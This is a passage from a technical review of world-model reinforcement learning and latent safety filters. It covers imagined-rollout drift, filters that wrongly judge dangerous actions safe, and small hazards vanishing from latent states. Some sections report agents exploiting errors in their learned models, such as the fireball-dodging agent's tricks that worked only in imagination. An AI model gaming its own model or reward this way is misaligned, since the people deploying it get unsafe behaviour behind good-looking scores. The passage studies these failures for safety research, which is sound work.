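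Choosing the most uncertain rollout weakens the comparison with the physical-state model, though, because if that model sometimes blows up, this choice will select a rollout that does. The comparison also uses a different simulator task and a different kind of model, so it can't show that latent states themselves cause the difference.

Selection could also explain part of the fall in uncertainty. The starting states were the ones with the highest disagreement out of many, and scores picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again, so some drop would occur even without an attractor. Another version of the paper used unusual starts designed by hand: a cheetah tripping over its front leg, a hopper in free fall, and a walker lying on its back. Disagreement again began high and fell quickly to the level of familiar starts, although these states had not been selected for high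 disagreement. Selection is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The decoder also adds error. It was trained on encoder states and may incorrectly decode predicted states that look different. Decoded images and decoded body positions largely agreed, which is somewhat reassuring, but both come from the same latent state and would share its faults. If attraction is real, decoder error should matter less late in a rollout, when the imagined states are back among those the decoder was trained on.

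The reward result needs more careful interpretation than it gets in the paper. The replay executes the imagined actions without adjusting to what happens in the simulator. A running cheetah is easy to trip, and leg movements timed for the imagined body will soon be mistimed for the real one. In a real run, the policy would see the stumble and adjust. The measured gap is therefore a fair measure of drift, but it probably exaggerates how much the model overestimates what the policy would earn. The gap is also biased toward showing overestimation, because a trained agent already gets most of the available reward, so almost any mismatch between body and actions can only reduce the real reward. Running the policy in the simulator from the same starting states and comparing total rewards would show how much overestimation remains.

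A driving agent may be a counter-example. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) compared real and imagined rewards on 512 recorded trajectories, using the recorded actions, and the mean absolute error rose from 0.855 at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth. The paper describes the predictions as conservative and attributes this to the difficulty of modelling rare events from little data. The predictions may not have been optimistic because the policy didn't choose actions in response to imagined states, or because typical driving data have lower rewards than data from a cheetah at full speed. Either way, attraction to familiar states produces overestimated reward only when those states have high rewards.

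That condition matters for safety. All four tasks in *Biased Dreams* reward the agent for how well its body moves and have no safety cost, so the paper doesn't measure whether imagined costs come out too low. They probably would for an agent that has learned to avoid collisions, because most of its recent data would be collision-free. If an agent's data contain many crashes, its imagined rollouts might drift toward crashes instead.

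Rollout length also matters. Dreamer usually trains on about 15 imagined steps, so most of a 50-step rollout lies beyond what the actor experiences in training. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, trained a DreamerV3 walker on 64-step rollouts. It reached a reward of about 400, compared with about 955 for the standard 15-step agent, and its training was unstable throughout. Overestimated reward late in the rollout would explain this, but so would several other things, and Schäfer and colleagues claim no causal link.

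### Do physical-state models really behave differently?

The contrast with physical-state models is less clear than *Biased Dreams* suggests. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published model that predicts physical state variables for a four-legged robot, and tested the ensemble that a follow-up method uses to penalise unreliable predictions. Over 100 steps, disagreement among the ensemble's members ranked errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it was much too small. If the spread had been correct, 68 per cent of errors would have been within one standard deviation. For the released model, only 4.6 per cent were.

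Part of the reason is that the released code feeds the average prediction of the five members back to all of them at every step. The members therefore start each step from the same point, so their spread never reflects the error that has built up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share within one standard deviation rose to 33 per cent.

The five predictors in the *Biased Dreams* ensemble similarly all score the same RSSM rollout instead of each following its own. Some of the gap between uncertainty and error could come from this set-up and not from the RSSM. Five complete world models, each imagining separately from the same start, might drift to different places and so reveal the accumulated error through their disagreement. They might also all drift to the same familiar gait, in which case the attractor account would be right and a bigger ensemble would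 not help. In the toy case, even with separate rollouts, the disagreement would be too small to signal the error. After five steps the five predictors would be at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08, a standard deviation of 0.02 against an error of 1.58.

In the quadruped model, disagreement was still higher for the worse predictions, but in the RSSM it no longer distinguished rollouts with unusual starts from ordinary ones.

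Whether a physical-state model becomes unstable depends heavily on how it was trained. On two held-out recordings, Singh found that a version trained on single steps had a normalised error of 3.8 after 368 steps, much worse than the 0.94 from always predicting the average state. A version trained on its own rollouts had an error of 0.54.

RSSM rollouts can also look more stable because the recurrent part of the model's state is bounded. It is the output of a gated network whose values stay between −1 and 1, whereas a predicted joint velocity can grow without limit. The bound explains why an RSSM rollout stays in a limited region, but not why it would move to the most familiar part of that region.

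### Possible causes

Berger and colleagues attribute the attraction to the variational design of the RSSM, in which an encoder and a predictor learn together to approximate the probabilities of hidden states. This explanation is a hypothesis, since they leave a formal analysis to future work. An earlier paper, Becker and Neumann's *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives the most specific mechanism proposed so far.

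An RSSM infers each state from the images up to that moment and never revises that estimate using later ones. In Becker and Neumann's example, someone tells you that a box contains a hamster, you believe it, and then a cat jumps out. You would normally conclude that the person lied, but if you couldn't revise your earlier belief, you would have to conclude that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. In the same way, the RSSM's transition model must represent every jump from a mistaken state estimate to a corrected one as a real change in the world.

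In a test on a small linear system with known equations, models trained with RSSM-style inference greatly overestimated the system's randomness. Their learned transition matrix was also about ten times further from the true matrix than the one learned with inference that used later observations.

The same effect might also create an attractor, though this extension is a conjecture. Suppose a blurred image leads the encoder to infer a leaning pole, and the next image shows it upright. The transition model then learns that leaning poles right themselves. Because common states occur more often, mistaken estimates will more often be corrected towards them than away from them, so the false transitions would tend to run from unusual states to familiar ones. A closely related effect in statistics is regression dilution, in which noise in a regression's input pulls the fitted slope towards zero.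 If the lean actually grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, and the noise in the estimated lean has a quarter of the variance of the lean itself, the fitted factor is 1.1 / 1.25 = 0.88, so the model predicts that a falling pole will recover. Becker and Neumann measured excess randomness and a poor transition matrix, but they did not measure a pull in any direction. The RSSM's memory of earlier images should also weaken the effect.

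Models without a variational encoder contract too, which counts against any purely variational explanation. In *LeHami*, Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) studied joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn to predict latent states directly and have neither a variational encoder nor an image decoder. They trained predictors on 8-step sequences from five simple mechanical systems, ran them for 30 to 70 steps, and divided the distance between rollouts by the distance between the true trajectories. A ratio below 1 means that the rollouts are closer together than they should be. With a transformer as predictor, the ratio was below 1 on all five systems, ranging from 0.92 on a motor-driven pendulum to 0.63 on a cart with a pole. Rollouts from a plain feed-forward network also contracted.

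Their explanation is that a small shrinkage compounds over many steps. A predictor that shrinks distances by 1 per cent per step keeps 92 per cent of them after 8 steps, which barely raises the training loss. After 50 steps it keeps about 60 per cent, but the loss doesn't penalise this because training rollouts never run that long.

To test this, Yalovetzky and colleagues kept the encoder but replaced the predictor with one built to preserve volume in latent space, using the mathematics of frictionless mechanics. Its rollouts did not merge. At long horizons it predicted positions better than the unconstrained predictors on four of the five systems, though at short horizons it was worse on two. The data and encoder were unchanged, so the form of the predictor can cause contraction on its own.

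Rollouts can be attracted to familiar states without contracting, however. They may all settle into the same running gait, each at a different point of the stride, without moving closer together. A model can also drift badly without contracting. In the *LeHami* experiments, one comparison model's predictions stayed as spread out as the real states but no longer matched the true state.

Not all learned latent models contract. Bhand and Joshi tested a small recurrent model on the same pole-and-cart task that *Biased Dreams* used. Their 20-step growth factor, described earlier, was between 1.41 and 1.55, whatever the weight of the multi-step training loss. On video of moving digits, without that loss, the factor was 0.91 with a 16-dimensional latent state and 4.96 with a 128-dimensional one. The pole-and-cart model learned from random actions rather than a skilled policy, so its data contained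 no dominant, well-rewarded behaviour for rollouts to return to. This would be consistent with the attractor coming from the data as much as from the architecture, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle it.

No direct replication of *Biased Dreams* seems to exist yet. The closest evidence comes from Schäfer and colleagues, who mainly tested whether a DreamerV3 walker's imagination responds to friction. They list as a limitation that the imagined body moves less and less per step as the rollout goes on. This slowing is compatible with rollouts settling into an undemanding region, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that they settle into fast, well-rewarded running. A more direct test would be to repeat the replay experiment with Becker and Neumann's alternative model, which, unlike the RSSM, revises past estimates. If the attraction persisted, the RSSM's inference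 scheme could not be its main cause.

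## How a dangerous action comes to look safe

When a rollout drifts, an action can come out looking better or worse than it really is. An agent that wrongly judges an action dangerous will usually do something else, which costs it time or reward. If it wrongly judges an action safe, it may take that action and crash. The argument that drift tends to produce false safety has four premises:

1. The agent learns from imagined outcomes. The actor, or the fallback policy of a safety filter, comes to prefer whatever the model predicts will turn out well.
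2. The safety score comes from real images. Nakamura and colleagues fit their margin classifier to the encoder states of labelled camera images, and the cost head of a Dreamer-style agent also trains on encoder states. During a rollout, the same score has to judge predicted states.
3. No image corrects the rollout. If the model places the robot on the wrong side of a post, every later prediction starts from there.
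4. Training picks the actions with the best predicted outcomes, so it favours actions that the model overrates.

If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous action is safe, the agent is more likely to choose that action than expected from the model's average error.

A more accurate safety score would not necessarily help, because the classifier only checks whether the predicted state shows a failure. If that state shows clear floor where there will really be a post, "safe" is the correct label for it, and the error is in the prediction.

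An agent can also favor overrated actions even if its model is not optimistic on average. Suppose several actions are equally safe, and the model overrates or underrates each by 0.5, independently and with equal probability. The average error is zero, but the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. With two actions, the model overrates at least one of them three times in four, so the error for the chosen action averages +0.25. With ten actions, it averages almost +0.5. Real errors are not independent, since a model that is wrong about one steering angle is probably wrong about the next one too. This weakens the effect, but a policy chooses again at every step, which gives it many more chances to find an overrated action.

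In reinforcement learning, the standard remedy for a similar bias in value estimates is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. *Dreamer-SAC* does this. It helps with errors that differ between the critics, but an error in the world model affects both because they learn from the same predicted states.

### The error inside a safety filter

In the safety value equation, a single false prediction can make a dangerous action look safe. For example, the wheeled robot is approaching a gap between two posts with a safety margin of 0.3, and it can brake or keep going. Keeping going would end in a collision, but the model predicts that the robot will get through.

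| Action | True value of the next state | Value of the predicted next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Push on | −1 | 0.8 |

The value of the current state is the smaller of the present margin and the best next value:

With correct predictions: V = min{ 0.3, max(0.2, −1) } = 0.2

With the false prediction: V = min{ 0.3, max(0.2, 0.8) } = 0.3

The model is wrong by 1.8 about one action, but the value V rises by only 0.1 because the present margin caps it. Someone monitoring V for warning signs would see almost no change.

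But the robot's behaviour changes completely. Pushing on has a predicted value of 0.8, well above the filter's threshold. No other action has a higher predicted value, so the fallback policy now pushes on too. With the threshold of 0.3 that Nakamura and colleagues used on their real arm, the filter can even cause a collision that would not have happened without it. If the task policy proposes to brake, the filter rejects the proposal because its predicted value of 0.2 is too low, then hands control to the fallback policy, which drives into the post.

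An equally large error in the other direction does much less harm. If pushing on were really worth 0.8 and the model predicted −1, V would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 and the robot would brake unnecessarily. Taking the maximum discards a pessimistic error as long as another acceptable action is available.

The effect on V is larger when no action can prevent failure. Suppose braking also comes too late and leads to −0.2. The correct value is then −0.2, which means failure is unavoidable, but the false prediction still gives 0.3. The filter therefore treats the state as safe when it should have kept the robot out of it.

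The threshold makes small errors in the model's value estimates mostly harmless. An action that leads to unavoidable failure has a true value below zero, so with a threshold of 0.3, the model must overrate it by more than 0.3 before the filter allows it. A higher threshold tolerates larger errors but causes more interventions.

Agents with a cost limit have the same weakness. In the earlier choice between a shortcut (reward 10, cost 1) and a detour (reward 7, no cost), an agent with correct predictions prefers the detour once the multiplier λ exceeds 3. If the model predicts a cost of only 0.1 for the shortcut, λ has to exceed 30. When the multiplier depends on imagined cost, it also grows a tenth as fast, so the agent needs about a hundred times as many updates to switch to the detour. If the predicted cost is zero, the agent prefers the shortcut however large λ becomes.

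### Fireballs, a jumping car and a stiff bag

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes this problem in an early agent that practised dodging fireballs inside a learned model of a video game. In some rollouts, the agent found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from shooting. It could also move in a way that made a fireball disappear as it began to form, but these tricks worked only in the model.

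Selecting overrated actions makes false safety more likely, but a model that never generates the hazard makes every action look safe. In the same experiments, when the researchers turned the model's randomness down until it was almost deterministic, the monsters never shot, whatever the agent did. A policy trained in that model usually achieved the perfect score of 2,100 in imagination but did worse than random play in the real game.

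*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example closer to robotics. A simulated car has to avoid a circle and a rectangle, and the training data never show it entering the rectangle. When the model rolls out actions that drive the car into the rectangle, the predicted car jumps back out to somewhere safe. Seo and colleagues explain that such models often turn unfamiliar inputs into familiar-looking predictions. This resembles the return to familiar states in the previous section, but here the prediction returns within a step or so, and to a state without a failure.

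The jump makes the filter accept a dangerous action only if no predicted frame before it gets a negative margin. The safety value is the lowest margin along the way, so one negative margin would mark the whole future as a failure, even if the car then jumped to safety. But the classifier has no examples of failure in the rectangle either, so it is quite possible that none of those frames gets a negative margin. The same gap in the data can thus cause both the wrong prediction and the failure to detect it. In a related test by Seo and colleagues, with 1,000 careful trajectories and only 50 random ones, an ordinary latent filter classified 30 per cent of the unsafe states as safe.

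A gap in the data can matter even when the scene looks familiar. Nakamura and colleagues trained a filter to stop a real robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles, using only the classic red bag. They then replayed a lifting motion that they knew would cause a spill. The filter prevented the spill with green and purple bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one of these, it started to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the red one, while the transition model could not predict that they would move differently.

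In that test, nobody had optimised the motion against the model. False safety can therefore occur without the fourth premise, as long as the predictions are wrong where they affect the safety judgement. A filter that guards a human operator or a separately trained policy also judges actions that were not optimised against its model. Optimisation affects such a filter only through its own value function and fallback policy.

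### When the missing data would have shown an escape

Gaps in the data do not always make a filter too optimistic. Nakamura and colleagues showed this with a simulated car that moves at a constant 1 metre per second and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The car can go straight, turn left or turn right. Its state is just a position and a heading, so the researchers could compute the correct safety value numerically and compare the filter's results with it.

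They first trained a world model on 2,000 trajectories of random actions that included all three options. The resulting filter was very accurate, with a false "safe" rate of 0.003, a false "unsafe" rate of 0.021, and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.984 out of 1. They then trained a model on data in which the car only went straight or turned left. This time the filter classified states as unsafe when the car could have escaped by turning right. The paper reports this result in words and a picture, without error rates, so we can't compare its size with the first filter's errors.

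The filter was too cautious because the training data had no examples of a way out. In the jumping-car example, the data had no examples of the failure, so the prediction was too optimistic. This suggests that a model tends to miss the kind of outcome its training data lacks, whether an escape or a hazard. The rule is rough because a network can predict anything for an action it wasn't trained on. If the network had happened to predict that a right turn carries the car straight through the obstacle, the filter would have chosen right turns.

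Training data probably lack hazards more often than ordinary actions such as right turns, because teams that collect data on physical robots have good reason to avoid accidents. Nakamura and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict and so needs some unsafe behaviour in its training data. For the bag task, they could easily record 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets on the table, but recording a delivery robot falling down a staircase would be expensive.

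### Do short rollouts prevent it?

One objection is that designers already keep rollouts short and restart them from real observations. Seo and colleagues, for example, stop theirs after 20 or 30 steps.

Shortening the horizon limits errors that need many steps to grow, but the false prediction in the worked example arose in a single step, so even a one-step horizon would include it.

Value learning can also make dangerous states look safe further back than a single rollout reaches. Suppose braking comes too late, so that the state in front of the posts has a correct value of −0.2 and a false one of 0.3. Suppose also that an earlier state has a margin of 0.6, and that every action from it leads to the state in front of the posts. The earlier state's value is the smaller of 0.6 and the next state's value, so it is also 0.3 instead of −0.2. The next update passes the error to the state before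 that. Even one-step rollouts would spread the error, because each update copies a value back by one step.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if, for some pair of policies, it predicts a higher return for the one that does worse in reality. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that almost every imperfect model is exploitable if the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases in which all policies do equally well.

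The proof compares the small changes to a policy that would improve its real return with those that would improve the return predicted by the model. Unless the two sets of changes match exactly, some small change raises the predicted return and lowers the real one, so the model ranks the original and changed policies in the wrong order. If the sets match for every policy, predicted and real returns give the same ranking. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not remove the problem.

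This only proves that a wrongly ranked pair exists. The difference between the two policies may be tiny, and training may never find them. The paper therefore also derives a safe horizon, within which the model cannot reverse any pair by more than a chosen amount ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 it is

H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

where δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any single step. The horizon that counts is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

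DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, which gives a horizon of about 333 steps. To rule out reversals worth more than a tenth of the maximum return, δ would have to be below about 0.0003 for every state and action. With a 15-step horizon, a δ of 0.008 would be enough. An agent that imagines 15 steps and uses a critic to estimate the return after that is closer to the 333-step case, at least to the extent that the critic learns from imagined rewards.

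The formula describes the worst case, so ordinary models may do much better. It applies to discounted sums, such as an expected reward or cost, but not to the filter's value function, which depends on the single worst moment. Extending it to agents that see only camera images is an open problem.

Some evidence suggests that exploitation can stay small in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans by adjusting its actions to raise the predicted return, which should make it good at finding the model's mistakes. On Acrobot Swingup, where a two-link pendulum has to swing upright, the predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper says this is probably because the horizon was short and the agent replanned at every step. However, this result comes from one task, which has no measure of unsafe behavior. A model could predict returns very well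 on average and still fail to predict a collision that happens once in a thousand episodes.

Safety filters get a new camera image before each decision, much like a planner that replans at every step. If the filter wrongly approves an action, the next image may reveal the danger, but this helps only if the situation is still recoverable. In *When World Models Lie*, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The ordinary latent filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. The trained model's normal errors were enough to cause this failure, without any change to the environment.

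The same paper tests a car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. If the model predicts 10 centimetres of travel per step, the car actually covers 15. Even this small error matters, because it occurs at every step and always leaves the car closer to the obstacle than predicted. The car with the ordinary filter collided.

### Learning from real mistakes

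Agents that keep collecting experience are better able to correct a model that makes a dangerous action look safe. If such an agent's model wrongly predicts that it can fit between two posts, the agent will try, hit one, and add the collision to its data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes how DayDreamer, a version of Dreamer for physical robots, updates its model and policy while the latest policy gathers new data.

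*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trains an agent by alternating between real and imagined play in a battle game with ten heroes. The imagined episodes last 1,400 time steps, far longer than usual. A policy trained only in imagination won 70.2 per cent of its real games on one of the two sides. The paper attributes this to the new data from real play, which correct the model in the situations the policy reaches. This is good evidence that long rollouts don't have to ruin a policy. It is weaker evidence about safety, because an agent can lose three games in ten and still count as successful.

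This defence requires the agent to make the mistake in reality first, which is acceptable for a small wheeled robot but not for a car among pedestrians. The model may also need several accidents to learn to predict a rare hazard reliably.

Over time, an online agent should correct more of its optimistic errors than its pessimistic ones. It tries actions that look safe and finds out when they are not, but it avoids actions that look dangerous, so it may never discover that some of them are harmless. This prediction follows from how the agent collects data, and it assumes that the agent does not explore actions it predicts are dangerous.

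Latent safety filters usually lack this correction. Nakamura and colleagues train their filter entirely inside a frozen world model because further practice in the real environment could be unsafe. Seo and colleagues also use a fixed dataset. If the filter has learned that continuing is safe, it can approve the same mistake again after the first collision, until someone adds the new data and retrains both the model and the filter. The argument that a dangerous action can look safe is therefore considerably stronger for filters trained on fixed data than for agents that keep learning.

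### Errors that exaggerate the danger

The remaining objection is that a model's errors may be pessimistic to begin with. This can happen when the latent state doesn't separate safe situations from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* points out that a filter can then reject the unsafe cases only by rejecting the safe ones too. Its designer has to choose between false alarms and missed dangers, and a cautious designer will choose false alarms.

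*Dreamer-SAC* measures this more directly. Its driving agent receives a penalty of 40 points for a collision or for leaving the road, while most rewards in normal driving are close to zero. In the comparison with recorded trajectories described earlier, the model predicted ordinary rewards well but predicted severe penalties more often than they occurred. The latent states also matched poorly. Their cosine similarity, which would be 1 for states pointing in the same direction, was 0.438 after the first step and 0.371 after the fifth, so most of the mismatch appeared in the first step.

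This is clear evidence that drift does not necessarily make the world look safer. But the test used recorded actions, so it measured the model's errors before training had selected any actions. A model can predict too many crashes overall and still underestimate the risk of a few dangerous manoeuvres, and training would select those.

Other results in *Dreamer-SAC* suggest that this may have happened. When the researchers lengthened the imagined rollouts from 5 steps to 20, the critics' value estimates rose to their highest level, while the actual return fell from 371.4 to 285.6. The estimates became too optimistic even though the agent used two critics and its model exaggerated crashes, at least over five steps. Selection would explain this, but the longer rollouts also changed the training targets and the proportion of imagined data, so the result could have other causes.

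The paper also reports that its DreamerV3 baseline drove faster than Dreamer-SAC (39.7 against 25.5 kilometres per hour) and collided more often (2.88 against 1.56 collisions per kilometre). It suggests that DreamerV3, which trained its policy only on imagined data, may have learned to exploit errors in its model. The paper's other results make this explanation doubtful. PPO, which has no world model, had 3.72 collisions per kilometre. Removing the real data from Dreamer-SAC's policy training lowered its return only from 371.4 to 347.5, still far above DreamerV3's 189.2. Most of the gap in return must therefore come from something other than the use of imagined data. The paper gives no collision rates for the version without real data, which would have been a more useful comparison.

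## How training on pixels can lose small hazards

In most of the examples so far, the latent state contained the hazard at the start of the rollout, and the error arose when the model predicted what came next. A hazard can also be missing from the latent state from the first step, even though the camera image plainly shows it. This can happen because the image loss adds up errors pixel by pixel, and a small hazard covers few pixels.

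### What a small post is worth

The wheeled robot's camera image has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels. A distant post covers 4 × 4 = 16 of them, or 0.39 per cent of the image. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the loss is the sum of squared errors (in one colour channel, for simplicity). If the decoder reconstructs bare floor where the post should be, and the brightness is off by 0.5, each of the 16 pixels has a squared error of 0.25.

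Erasing the post: 16 × 0.25 = 4.0

An error of 0.001 on each of the other pixels: 4,080 × 0.001 = 4.08

A squared error of 0.001 is a brightness error of about 0.03, or 8 steps on the usual 256-step scale, which is hard to see. A missing post therefore adds about as much to the loss as a faint error in the shade of the floor and walls. A model with limited capacity can lower its loss by leaving out the post and using that capacity to make the floor slightly more accurate.

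If the post were in every image, training would probably recover it eventually. Once the loss on the rest of the image fell to 0.001 per pixel, the missing post would make up half of the remaining loss. But if the post appears in only one frame in a hundred, leaving it out adds just 0.04 to the average loss per frame, as much as an error of less than one brightness step on every pixel.

The KL term penalizes the encoder for recording the post. If the post is equally likely to first appear in any of 256 places, recording its position takes ln 256, or about 5.5 nats, of information that the model could not have predicted. At DreamerV3's weight of 0.1 on the encoder's side of the KL loss, the penalty is at most about 0.55. That is less than the 4.0 reduction in loss from keeping the post in a single frame, and a stationary post becomes predictable once it is in memory. The KL term alone is therefore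 unlikely to erase the post in DreamerV3. It matters more if its weight is higher, or if the hazard moves unpredictably and the penalty recurs in every frame.

In *MuDreamer*, a 2024 variant of DreamerV3 without the reconstruction loss, raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.2 sometimes removed detail from the floor and the robot's shadow in images decoded from the latent state. The average score on 20 control tasks fell from 785 to 604.

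A cost head should encourage the model to represent the post, since predicting collisions requires it. But collisions are rare. If one step in 1,000 has a cost, a head that ignores the image and always predicts a probability of 0.001 has an average loss of only 0.008 nats per step. Perfect collision prediction could reduce the loss by no more than that, which is a fifth of the 0.04 that the image loss assigns to a post seen in one frame in a hundred. A designer can raise the weight of the cost loss, but has to know to do so.

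### Object vanishing

Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, called this fault "object vanishing". They compared the first Dreamer with a version that has no image decoder, on five tasks where the key object is small or thin.

| Task | Dreamer | Dreaming (no decoder) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 698 | 925 |
| Reach a small target (Reacher Hard) | 8 | 868 |
| Turn a spinner to a small target | 264 | 752 |
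| Reach with a robot arm | 652 | 845 |
| Insert a millimetre-sized connector | 169 | 629 |

The Reacher result is the most informative because the task also has an easy version with a larger target. Dreamer scored 947 on that version, slightly more than Dreaming's 905. The arm and the agent are the same in both versions, so the smaller target probably caused the failure.

Removing the decoder was not enough to stop models from losing small objects. Dreaming has no decoder and matches latent states to images with a contrastive loss. On Reacher Hard, a simpler contrastive version of Dreamer scored only 115, and Dreaming scored 11 when Okada and Taniguchi trained it without random image cropping.

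Dreaming also lost other information. It scored lower than Dreamer on three of four locomotion tasks, including Walker Walk, where it scored 469 against Dreamer's 955. The camera follows the robot in these tasks, so the robot's speed is visible only in the floor moving past. The robot's posture is enough to tell the images apart, and in the cheetah task the checkered floor pattern vanished from the latent state. Unlike reconstruction, which tends to lose details that cover few pixels, a contrastive loss can lose anything that isn't needed to tell images apart.

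In plain scenes, later versions of Dreamer have much less trouble with small objects. DreamerV3 scores 957 on the ball-catching task and 499 on Reacher Hard, after up to ten times as many environment steps as in the 2020 comparison.

### Busy backgrounds

The problem returns when the background is complicated. *MuDreamer* tested DreamerV3 on 20 control tasks with the plain backgrounds replaced by videos filmed from moving cars. DreamerV3 averaged 84, compared with 740 on plain backgrounds. On the ball-catching task it scored 28, slightly below the 32 scored by random play. Its decoded images showed the background in detail but left out the robot's body, so a model can leave out even large objects when the rest of the image is hard enough to reconstruct.

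*MuDreamer* learns its latent state by predicting rewards, future returns and the agent's own past actions. It averaged 517 with video backgrounds and scored 905 on ball catching. But none of the agents tested could cope with Reacher Hard, which puts a tiny target in front of a moving background. *MuDreamer* scored 14 there, compared with 7 for random play, and no other agent did better.

Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, kept the pixel loss but trained the decoder to reproduce a version of the image in which everything except the task-relevant objects is blacked out. The agent still sees the whole image. In the earlier arithmetic, if the robot and the post together cover 300 pixels and the black area is easy to reproduce, an error of 0.001 on each of the robot's 284 pixels adds only 0.28 to the loss, while erasing the post adds 4.0.

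With exact masks from the simulator, the agent did about as well on most of the six tasks as a Dreamer agent trained without distractions. It did worse at making a cheetah run, probably because the mask left out the ground. This matters for safety because someone has to decide what is relevant. If the mask leaves out the post, the training target is black where the post stands, and the encoder learns to ignore it. Masks from an automatic segmentation model caused a milder form of this problem. Kim and colleagues raised the cheetah's score from 486 to 619 by ignoring the loss on pixels that the mask had probably blacked out by mistake.

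### Recent models without reconstruction

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) make a better case for dropping the decoder in *R2-Dreamer*. They shrank the key objects in five control tasks to a few pixels, making the ball a twelfth of its normal size and the Reacher target a third. Their agent replaces the decoder with a loss that trains each feature computed from the latent state to correlate with the matching feature of the encoded image and with no other. It did substantially better than DreamerV3 on the tasks with shrunken objects and about as well on the standard ones.

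One likely reason is that this loss first rescales every feature to the same spread. A feature that tracks a tiny ball then counts as much as one that tracks the floor, although the encoder still has to produce that feature. Adding random image shifts made the agent much worse on the tasks with shrunken objects, whereas Dreaming depended on random crops to find its small objects. Shifting or cropping images may therefore help preserve one small hazard but lose a smaller one.

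Other results are mixed. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) reports gains on memory and navigation tasks without a loss on standard control. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) tested their decoder-free agent in Crafter, a simplified version of *Minecraft*. It scored 16.2 per cent on a measure that favours rare achievements, against 14.5 for DreamerV3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two earlier decoder-free agents had scored 7.3 and 4.7 per cent. Dreamer-CDP collected less reward than DreamerV3 (9.8 against 11.7).

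These scores measure how well an agent performs its task, so they are indirect evidence about hazards. If a post affects only the cost, an agent can ignore it and still get a perfect reward. A latent state learned from rewards and returns might therefore be more likely to omit the post than one learned from pixels.

*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) measured the content of latent states more directly, by fitting a linear regression from the latent state to the positions of objects. In one test, Dreamer's latent state explained 81 per cent of the variance in distractors but only 46 per cent of the variance in what the task depended on. In another, the figures were 1 and 79 per cent, so what a pixel-trained latent state keeps depends heavily on the scene.

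An object can also vanish after the encoder has captured it. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) shows a 64-step rollout in which a robot arm carries an object to a basket. In a model retrained only on latent errors, the object is missing from steps 28 to 40 and reappears only in the basket. The final state looks right, so checking only the last frame would not reveal the error.

### Pretrained image features

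Designers can also use a pretrained encoder, as DINO-WM does. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) built safety filters on five sets of pretrained features in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*. They measured violations by the average number of failure states per episode.

In a task where a simulated car has to avoid two obstacles, the car had 8.18 violations without any filter. It had more, between 8.44 and 9.80, with four of the five filters that used frozen features. These filters judged each action directly, without predicting the next state. With the best filter, which used a summary vector from DINOv2, the car had 4.96 violations. When the researchers also trained the DINOv2 encoder on the safety task, violations fell to 0.60.

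Such fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. In a harder driving task, it cut the DINOv2 filter's violations from 48.6 to 30.7, but it also lowered the share of episodes that reached the goal from 44 to 26 per cent. Without a filter, the car had 61.1 violations and always reached the goal. Fine-tuning also changed the latent space, so the world model trained on the old features would have needed retraining.

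An encoder trained from scratch for the safety task had 36.0 violations in the harder task, fewer than any frozen encoder that judged actions directly. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) found a similar pattern in navigation. A policy that didn't predict the future collided in 18.1 per cent of episodes. The rate rose to 22.0 per cent when the policy learned to predict pretrained features, and fell to 13.5 per cent when it predicted features learned for its own task. Pretrained features avoid the competition between pixels during the agent's own training, but they weren't trained specifically to represent this robot's hazards either.

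### When safe and unsafe states look the same

A filter can't distinguish situations that share a latent state. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart balancing a pole on a track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rate of turn but drops the cart's position and speed. Two runs that start with the cart in different places have identical latent states and actions throughout, but one cart runs off the track after 1.8 seconds and the other runs off the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

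The pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so the latent model can predict its own states perfectly. Drift measured in latent space would be zero, and no monitor that reads only latent states and actions could distinguish the two runs.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* measures how common such confusion is in recorded data. Two images rarely produce exactly the same latent state, so the method groups similar latent states and actions into cells. The "overlap" is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose 1,000 transitions fall into three cells:

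| Cell | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 600 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 1 |
| C | 100 | 99 |

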